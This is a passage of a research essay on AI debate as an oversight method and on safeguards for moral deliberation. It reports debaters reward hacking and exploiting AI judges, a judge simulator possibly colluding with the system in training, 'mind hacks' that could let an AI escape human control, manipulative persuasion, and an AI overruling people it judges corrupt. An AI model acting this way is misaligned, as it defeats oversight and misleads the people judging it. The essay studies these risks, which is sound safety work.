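Other studies report different order effects. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously because earlier work had found a bias toward the second speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI models discussed a question in turn and settled it by majority vote, without a separate judge. A strong model grouped with two weak ones had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked language models to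 rank the arguments in online debates. With plain instructions, ranking quality varied with an argument's position, perhaps because later arguments come with more context. Showing the models worked examples reduced this effect.

These studies use different formats and measure different things, so they don't give a single value of w for human or AI judges. The direction of the bias may depend on the length of the speeches, the instructions and what the judge already knows, so a correction that suits one format could make judging worse in another.

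### Opinions that keep swinging

Irving and colleagues recognised that debate would be failing if each new statement, even at the end, swung the judge to the other side. They proposed measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. By the last statement, further argument should no longer change that opinion.

This test would catch the judge with w = 0.5. However long the debate runs, she sides with whoever spoke last, like the reader who moves halfway toward each author. A judge with w = 0.8 who hears the false side first changes her mind after each of the first five replies, then stays with the truth. A longer debate would help her, and the measurements would show roughly how long it needs to be.

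The test would miss a judge who relies too much on first impressions. If w = 2 and the false side speaks first, she believes that side after the first speech and never changes her mind, so her opinions look stable. Someone would have to run the same debate in the other order to find the problem.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the effect of speaking order seems to have faded during the debate. Three AI agents, a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one, discussed political topics in all six orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' early attitudes leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had spoken first. This is mildly encouraging, although the agents were giving their own views and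 did not have to reach a verdict.

A debate can also be too long for its judge. Irving and colleagues imagine one with a hundred statements, where the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this is enough, because she can check each short stretch separately, like the amateur at the Go match. They suspect that people would find this unnatural and make more mistakes. Checking this way also works only if each statement narrows the dispute left by the previous one. If the debaters are making separate points, she will be unable to consider the first 97 when she decides who won.

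### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's prior beliefs can give one side of a debate an advantage. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob has only one line of argument to change the judge's mind, and it may rely on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge rejects.

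In the example with strengths of 3 and 2, if her existing belief adds 1.5 to the false side, that side has 3.5 and wins in either order, even if she remembers every word. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence her bias directly. Irving and colleagues point out that this would help if reducing belief bias is easier than increasing it, and would otherwise do harm.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some reason for optimism about human judges. Several compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger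 aircraft have never existed.

| Human judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar technical topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in all three groups. The skeptics gained about as much as the mainstream judges, so their outlook did not prevent them from being persuaded by argument. But they were right about most of the claims before they read anything, so many of them did not start with a false belief. For skeptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was also small enough to be due to chance.

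The judges in Carro and colleagues' study started with a wrong general belief that made the wrong specific answer more plausible, which is closer to Alice's false opening. Debate helped these judges too. But the beliefs concerned obscure technical subjects, such as supersonic aviation, that few people build their lives around. A judge's opinion about what she owes to animals or strangers may be much harder to change.

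### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments she could not have come up with and adjusts when someone points out her bias, so debaters do best by making good arguments and exposing errors. A weak judge welcomes anything that supports her bias and ignores the reply. Debaters then do best by appealing to that bias, and she may end up with worse answers than if nobody had advised her.

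This suggests that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. The region in between could be very large, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

The last-speaker example has such a threshold. For arguments of strength 3 and 2, w has to be above 2/3, and for strengths of 10 and 9, above 0.9. A judge with w = 0.8 therefore gets easy questions right in either order but sides with whoever speaks last on closer ones. Contested questions of value are presumably among the closer ones, if they have a true side at all.

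Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges partly fit the conjecture. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were mostly weaker models. In one set of experiments, the judge's instructions gave it a right or wrong general belief about the topic.

| AI judge | Belief in its instructions | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right | 91.4% | 93.4% |
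| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Wrong | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it started with, and made GPT-5.2 perform worse when its starting belief was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead corrected some of its errors. It is unclear how much this reveals about belief bias, because a model that keeps to a false belief given in its instructions may just be following them.

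Without such instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 85.3%, almost the same as GPT-5.2, but fell to 79.0%. This drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy before a debate is a poor guide to whether the debate will help.

A judge can also fail because of a simple misunderstanding. Irving and Askell tried informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with one expert lying. In one debate, the judge, a layperson who had been present throughout, picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. A stronger honest argument wouldn't have helped if it still answered a question the judge didn't think was being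 asked. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions.

### Attacks on the judge

Irving and colleagues also consider mind hacks, in which a very capable AI system uses text to make a person do something dangerous. This would be a more extreme form of hijacking than winning with a bad argument, because the judge might help the system escape human control.

Their defence is to keep statements short, because they think one short sentence is unlikely to hack anyone's mind. If Alice needs many sentences, Bob has a chance to point out what she is doing and win. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that an AI persuader lost its advantage over coached human debaters when researchers limited the length and speed of its responses. But the limit also leaves an honest debater less room to explain anything difficult.

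They hope that people could detect the first successful hacks safely. One sign would be a debater that suddenly starts to win every time it goes first. This would be less clear with judges who already favour the first speaker, though a jump from winning 60% of those debates to winning 100% would still be easy to notice. The sign would be useless if the first successful hack freed the system before anyone checked its record.

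Relying on Bob has a further problem. People may be safe because neither debater ever tries a hack, or because debate would correct a debater that tried one. If only the first is true, a single lapse could be disastrous. Training that produces two consistently honest debaters also gives Bob little practice at stopping an attack.

Milder attacks already appear in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI debaters with rewards from an AI judge. When one debater, Alice, spoke alone, she learned tricks such as impersonation and adding comments like "The judge is convinced." The paper compares this setup with one in which a second debater, Bob, replies to Alice, and another in which Alice can then answer him.

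Bob's reply easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge. Letting Alice answer him raised the judge's accuracy nearly to the level a normal judge reached without her answer. In the last-speaker example, an extra speech would have helped Alice whether or not she was right, so the improvement suggests that this judge learned something from what she said. Even with the extra turn, the weakened judge's verdicts became less reliable during training. They started out less reliable than a normal judge's verdicts without that turn and declined at a similar rate. Carro and colleagues mention 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but debaters again learned to exploit the judge.

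### Random and systematic errors

A judge doesn't have to be right every time for training to work. Suppose she picks the wrong side 40% of the time, at random. An honest debater facing a liar would win about 6,000 out of 10,000 debates, and luck would typically change this by only about 50. Training should therefore still reward honesty.

Now suppose another judge is wrong only 10% of the time, but always on the same kinds of question. Her overall record is much better, but debaters can learn to recognise those questions, and lying wins every time on them. More training would reinforce lying on those questions.

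Asking more judges doesn't help if they share the error. Suppose the accuracy rates that Liu and colleagues found for each speaking order held for every question, and 101 people voted independently on each debate. The majority would be right more than 99% of the time when the correct side spoke first, and about 3% of the time when it spoke second. If each order came up equally often, overall accuracy would be about 51%, no better than the 52% for a single judge.

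This is why systematic error is central to a 2025 document from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It sketches a safety case for an AI agent that a company trains by debate and uses internally for AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. UK AISI assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people have to judge. It expects random errors to average out during training, so the assumption is about systematic ones.

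The assumption is that people's judgments are not systematically too far from reality, and that the AI model simulating those judgments is not too far off from the people. The second part could fail if the simulator deliberately misrepresented people's judgments, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. UK AISI hopes to rule this out by showing that the simulator isn't capable of it, which may be possible because a judge can be much weaker than the debaters.

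The first part is harder to support. In subjects like mathematics, researchers can run trial debates and compare people's verdicts with the truth, but success there may not carry over to other subjects. Where the right answers aren't known, researchers can check only for biases they already know about. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case.

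It also makes the task easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgments, partly on the expectation that people have less systematic bias about the rest. This is reasonable for a research assistant, but it means that even a successful argument wouldn't show that debate can reveal what an ideal judge would say about factory farming.

In its post on dodging systematic human errors, UK AISI tries to tolerate some mistakes instead of ruling them out. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. Bob may then overrule the human's answers on any set of questions making up at most ε of the total. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about everything.

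It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, debaters may learn to steer every debate toward that 1%. The judge would then be wrong nearly all the time, even though the 1% figure was accurate. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but it would be a new assumption that people are mostly right about those questions.

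Bob could also have too much power. Questions about factory farming are probably far less than 1% of all questions, so he might be able to overrule every human answer on the subject. One commenter raised a similar objection about computer programs, and another doubted that anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. For questions of value, this means checking the actual judge against a slightly more ideal one, and the larger team may share her biases.

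### Questions without an answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, such as who committed a fictional crime or whether a claim about a technology is true. Irving and Askell explain that experimenters need a known answer to tell whether the right side won, even though people want to use debate where they have no other source of truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal in subjects where the answers can be checked, and describes this as a narrower condition than a full safety case would need.

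Even when an answer key shows that a judge chose correctly, the debate may not be the reason. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that evaluators usually have some prior belief about which answer is likely. According to its conference summary, the paper's reanalysis of earlier work on simple oversight methods found that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models become more capable.

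Harder questions may also need a different kind of judging. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If three of Bob's points all rest on the same survey, a judge who adds up their strengths counts the survey three times. She might notice this in a detective story, but in a dispute about how to treat animals, it may not be obvious that three moral intuitions all come from the same childhood experience.

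Some tests don't require a complete answer key. Irving and Askell give the example of judging job applications. We may not know which applicants deserve an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether a name sounds Black or white. Experimenters could therefore change only the name and see whether debate makes judges more or less consistent.

Researchers could test the effect of speaking order in the same way, by showing one group of judges a debate about factory farming with Alice first and another group the same arguments with Bob first. If 60% of the first group sided with Alice but only 40% of the second did, order would be affecting at least a fifth of the verdicts, whoever was right. If the share was 60% in both groups, the judges might still share a bias unrelated to order.

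## Proposed safeguards and what each one covers

The most direct safeguard against path dependence is to run a long deliberation several times, with different people or in different orders, and act only on the conclusions that the runs share. The idea is the same as swapping the speaking order in a debate to see whether order affects the judge's verdict. Other proposals mainly address hijacking or drift, and some only specify what an AI should do when nobody knows the answer.

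### Acting only where the runs agree

Take the reader who moves halfway toward each author but ignores anyone whose view is more than 0.5 from hers. Besides what she owes to strangers, she now asks how much a fish's suffering matters compared with a person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. She starts at 0.1 because she grew up believing that fish feel nothing. Suppose that belief is false, and two of the three authors she reads describe the experiments that show it.

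| Question | Her starting view | The authors' views | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she owes to strangers | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 in one order, 0.3 in the other |
| How much fish matter | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.15 in all six orders |

The runs disagree about strangers, so she knows that her conclusion depends on the reading order and doesn't act on it. They agree exactly about fish, because she listens only to the author at 0.2, who moves her to 0.15. The other two are still more than 0.5 away, so she ignores them whether she reads them first or last. Under the test, she should act on her view about fish, even though it takes no account of the best evidence.

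Running the deliberation with different people can help. A friend who follows the same rule but starts at 0.5 on fish ends up between 0.44 and 0.66, depending on the order. Their disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not who is mistaken. If the friend had also grown up believing that fish feel nothing, she would have agreed with the first reader.

Requiring every run to agree can also leave too many questions undecided. Suppose ten runs each have an independent 5% chance of going astray on a question. All ten will reach the right answer only 60% of the time, so the other 40% of questions would be left undecided. Requiring only eight of the ten to agree would leave about 1% undecided.

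Like the earlier comparison of a hundred copies, the method detects random drift but misses a bias that pushes all the runs in the same direction. It also detects hijacking by a bad argument if only a few runs encounter that argument.

### Intuition and reasoning as checks

A person's intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, which is a small version of this safeguard. Dai doubts that this internal check would work against something that searched hard for ways to get past both.

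Suppose one wrong argument in a thousand fools a person's intuition, one in a thousand fools her reasoning, and the two fail independently. Then only one wrong argument in a million fools both, so the wrong arguments she meets by chance will very rarely persuade her. But a persuader that can try a million wrong arguments on an accurate model of her has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Her real odds are probably worse, because people often use their reasoning to defend what they already feel.

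The check is less effective against path dependence, because a philosopher's verdicts and principles could agree even though both depended on which case came first, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

When a deliberator's intuition and reasoning disagree, she has a reason to stop but still lacks an answer. Sometimes she is so confident in one that she rejects the other.

### Waiting until she is ready

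Letting members of the protected community wait until they feel ready before taking on stranger experiences mainly protects them against hijacking. For example, someone could study how fiction persuades people before reading the novel that turns altruists into egoists.

Shah objected that idealized people would be judging real circumstances from afar. Christiano replied that a person's idealized self could choose the experiences she thought best for reaching correct views, instead of getting those that technology or competition happened to allow. Shah accepted this, and explained that he had thought the safe setting was meant to keep out corrupting experiences altogether.

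The reply works only if she chooses well, which drift or a dislike of unpleasant experiences could prevent.

Her choices pick out one of the possible orders, and there is some reason to prefer an order she chose herself. But that order may still depend on chance, as it did for the reader who picked each book based on what she had already read.

### A chain of short delegations

Another approach asks a person to judge only what she might be like tomorrow, not what she might become in a thousand years. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, describes the idea in an appendix.

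Most of the report is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with a security camera, when people can't check for themselves. The appendix assumes that this works for plain questions and uses it to define a goal for the AI.

1. The AI considers many possible futures, most of which contain a version of the person tomorrow.
2. She asks plain questions about what happens to each version and picks the one whose decisions she trusts most. If one version missed a meal and another didn't, she would probably pick the one who ate. Call her choice H<sub>1</sub>.
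3. The AI predicts whom H<sub>1</sub> would pick in the same way. This is H<sub>2</sub>, who picks H<sub>3</sub>, and so on.
4. After a very long chain, the AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

If she is about to die, or thinks someone else would decide more wisely, she can choose another person or even a machine instead of a version of herself.

Christiano preferred this to his 2012 definition mainly because it was never clear that an AI capable of gaining power could also reason about the abstract mathematics in the earlier version. The new definition relies on questions that should be easier, because they concern people much like those the AI already knows and futures that any power-seeking AI would have to predict anyway. He worried less that the simulated people in the 2012 version were very unlike real ones and might reach different conclusions.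 In the chain, people live in the real world and their AI protects them.

The AI doesn't need to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail. It mostly has to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they know what they want. This assumes that the AI can do both at once, and that people are content to wait.

A chain of daily delegations can still drift. The report says that small errors at each step could send the process "off the rails", but that ordinary life carries the same risk because everyone already relies on each day's self to pass things on to the next. But a thousand years of daily choices involves 365,000 delegations, about twelve times as many as a long human life. If serious errors are permanent, the chance of one must be below about 1 in 3.5 million per delegation to give the whole chain a 90% chance of avoiding them.

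Whether anything corrects drift along the chain depends on how each delegate chooses her successor. If she compares the candidates only with herself, each day's delegate can approve a small change, and nobody ever compares the latest delegate with the first. If she also considers what the original person would have thought, that might correct the drift, but it could also block learning.

Dai also asked how the AI could find out what the last delegate thinks it should do today, since she will be busy with her own life. Putting a copy of her in a virtual room and explaining the situation would again involve a simulated person who knows she is hypothetical. Christiano answered that, ideally, each delegate would judge only her own future. If the AI then couldn't give her what she wanted, it would return to an earlier step and consider a different choice.

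He didn't think the strong form of this could work, though. A delegate might become wise enough to recognize a mistake in her past but keep quiet about it, because if the AI went back and chose differently, her life would never happen.

*Updating Utility Functions* describes a similar chain, in which each group of emulated people deliberates for a fixed number of years, writes down its best guess about human preferences, and leaves notes for the next group. The post assumes, for the sake of argument, that the guesses approach a limit. That assumption would fail if the deliberation switched between two views for longer and longer spells. The notes could also pass an early group's arbitrary choices on to every later group.

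### Catching manipulation because it is rare

Someone who checks on tomorrow's self can see whether she has eaten, but not whether a conversation has subtly changed her values. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a person who watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips, and when she looks back, she finds nothing wrong with how she reached this decision.

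The proposed defence compares her with the people she might have become had she watched a different advert. Beforehand, she had no strong preference among many adverts, so she would have been equally happy to delegate to any of the resulting versions of herself. If 999 out of a thousand versions think that a life of making paperclips would be a waste, the AI can treat the remaining one's opinion as suspect without knowing how the advert worked, or even that it was manipulative.

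This safeguard uses agreement between runs to protect against hijacking. It assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone carefully selects for it. The AI must also work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, and the report leaves open whether the AI could answer such questions.

The defence fails when the error is common. Suppose people think clearly only in the air they evolved to breathe, and slightly different mixtures of gases drive them mad, too slowly for an observer to notice. If 950 out of 1,000 possible atmospheres do this, the sane versions are the unusual ones, and the method treats madness as the correct result of deliberation. It doesn't distinguish between an unusual condition that led someone into error and one that allowed her to think properly.

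The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to. The AI could apply it without knowing why a particular condition, such as the air, matters. The AI shouldn't simply favour the default, because an adversary may have arranged it. The presumption offers some protection against drift caused by strange surroundings, but it doesn't help much in identifying which parts of a familiar life are necessary for good judgment.

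The AI might also have an incentive to make future people easy to please, since this could be simpler than serving them well. To prevent this, people in one possible future would rate a different one. Making the people in a future easier to please would then not raise that future's rating.

### Learning from actual people but answering to idealized ones

The protected community is also part of Dai's hybrid proposal, in which an AI treats actual people only as evidence about what the idealized people would conclude.

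Suppose people tell the AI for ten years that cruelty to animals is wrong, and then a manipulative campaign changes most of their minds. An AI that served their current wishes would go along with the change. The hybrid AI would check whether the idealized group, which never saw the campaign, would have changed its mind too. The proposal therefore protects against manipulation of actual people and against drift that comes from their circumstances, but not against drift or path dependence within the idealized group.

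It also depends on timing. If the campaign came in the first year, the AI might have learned about human values mostly from people who had already been misled, and it would have little basis for a better estimate.

Even a capable AI would need some way to recognise corruption. In his restatement of the proposal, Shah suggested that the AI could disregard people's stated values if those people met entirely new situations and began to contradict one another a lot. This seems like a poor test by itself, because the like-minded groups in Colorado came to agree more as they moved toward extremes, and careful people often disagree about a question that is new to them.

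An AI that overrules people whenever it believes they are corrupt would be dangerous if it were wrong. Many researchers would prefer a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it. But *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that people are rather bad at philosophy and strategy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters. Christiano has suggested that an AI could be corrigible to idealized people instead. Actual people who wanted to stop it would then have to rely on its estimate of what their idealized selves would say.

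### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano's essay on decoupling deliberation from competition proposes a way to protect actual people's thinking directly. Suppose two rival countries disagree about what to do with the resources of space. Each has AI systems that earn money, defend it and gather resources while its citizens take their time deciding what they want, and then use the resources accordingly. The countries could also give their citizens this time by pausing their competition, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, because either could give one side an advantage later.

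This protects people from adopting whatever values are most useful for winning. A comment in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* applies the same idea to AI's part in moral deliberation. It argues that people should decide when and how to involve AI, instead of having to accept its influence to stay competitive.

Persuasion is harder to separate out because people in the two countries need to talk to settle their differences. They could agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, or deliberate apart and meet again much later. But by then, one country might have decided to treat the other as an enemy. Christiano expects this part to be messy and has no clean solution.

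The separation may also fail if competition presents an AI with choices so unfamiliar that it can't tell what its owners would want. It would then have to ask them, and they would have to think about the competition after all.

Under the proposal, competition also stops correcting mistakes, since a country keeps its resources however foolish it becomes. Christiano suggests keeping safer kinds of competition, such as competing to be a good place to live. Careful deliberators could also look for choices that would make them lose in a real contest, and think hard about whether they still endorsed those choices.

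In a discussion of the essay, Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed about 20%, with half of that loss coming from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither figure is based on data. Christiano thought the main danger among the avoidable failures was that people would lock in a bad view, so he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. In the earlier calculation of capture and recovery, such restrictions would raise the chance of recovery, and raising it matters more than making capture slightly rarer.

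### Understanding philosophical reasoning

Someone still has to judge which successor is wiser, which experience a person is ready for, and which changes count as corruption. Dai thinks these judgments may require a much better understanding of metaphilosophy, or what philosophical reasoning is and how it works. People know much less about why philosophical arguments should lead to the truth than about why experiments do.

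A good enough theory of metaphilosophy could help with all three failures by explaining which changes of mind are learning and which are drift, when an argument persuades people for bad reasons, and whether one order of considerations is better than another. But nobody has one. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI manipulation may depend on solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields. He therefore doubts that people can deal with this risk without a long pause in AI development.

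Elsewhere, Dai says the problem needs a solution so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Universal agreement would end the arguments about how to deliberate, but it wouldn't prove the solution right, because a wrong argument that nobody could resist would produce the same agreement.

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, from November 2025, Dai argues that making obscure problems understandable matters more than working on any problem directly. Solving problems that decision-makers already understand may speed up the deployment of powerful AI, while a solution to a problem they don't understand will probably go unused. His list from the same month, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes metaphilosophy and ways human nature and AI design could interact badly. In an earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he complained that more people were visibly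 trying to improve AI's pictures of hands than its philosophical reasoning.

One participant in the discussion of Dai's list predicted that AI companies would ignore a complete solution to metaphilosophy if they were given one. Dai shares this worry but doubts that spreading power over AI more widely would help, because it isn't clear that the average person cares more about metaphilosophy than the head of an AI company does.

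A more basic objection is that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Someone torn between two incompatible ways of reasoning may feel as if she were unsure about a fact, but no discovery would settle the matter and she would have to choose. This would undermine the search for a single method, though not the need to think about the subject. If the choice is up to people, they can't leave it to an AI to find the answer. Other critics accept that some work on metaphilosophy is worthwhile but think Dai's goal is far too broad, and worry that the lack of a complete solution could be used to justify a pause with very large downsides.

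### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Their example is a game that may go on for a very long time, when the debaters have only 100 moves. Alice says that this isn't enough to settle who would win, and Bob disagrees. They test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could settle the question; otherwise, Alice was right to admit ignorance.

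Something similar might work for a path-dependent deliberation. Alice could say that the ideal judge has no single answer about factory farming, and name two orders of reading that lead to opposite views. Bob would win if he could show that one of those orders didn't lead to the view she claimed. This would let an honest debater report path dependence instead of choosing an endpoint. It wouldn't protect against hijacking, because if every order led to the same corrupt view, there would be no disagreement to report.

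The judge must not accept claims of ignorance too easily. If she accepts 80% of them whether or not they are justified, a debater who would win 75% of the time by giving the right answer is more likely to win by pleading ignorance. Irving and colleagues point out that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. People might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob can't win by pointing that out.

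Some recent debate experiments give debaters little opportunity to admit ignorance. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to concede or abandon the statement they had to defend. Under one set of judge instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice wins if her original answer is correct and Bob wins if it isn't. These rules suit questions with an answer key, but experiments that use them don't test how judges handle justified ignorance. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system whose agents must declare the questions they can't answer. Opponents can challenge them on these questions, and the system records disputes that end without a verdict as new uncertainties.

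### When doing nothing is safe

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* counts an AI as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work whatever the answer turns out to be. When the AI can't find such an action, it can usually do nothing and let people deliberate further. This safeguard doesn't correct drift, path dependence or hijacking. It can stop an uncertain answer from causing irreversible harm, but it offers no protection when the AI is confidently wrong.

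Sometimes a decision can't be put off. The paper gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who has to steer left or right around an obstacle, even if she isn't sure which is better.

Christiano has guessed that each year's delay in settling space would reduce its value by about a billionth, so a thousand years of deliberation would reduce it by about a millionth. That is a small loss to accept for even a slightly better chance of avoiding a permanent mistake. But if a rival would take the resources first, those who waited could lose nearly everything, so waiting this long depends on separating deliberation from competition or agreeing to pause.

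If factory farms are as bad as their critics believe, leaving them open during a century of careful thought would mean another century of suffering for the animals. An AI that doesn't know who is right could look for actions that make sense either way, such as helping to develop cheaper substitutes for meat.
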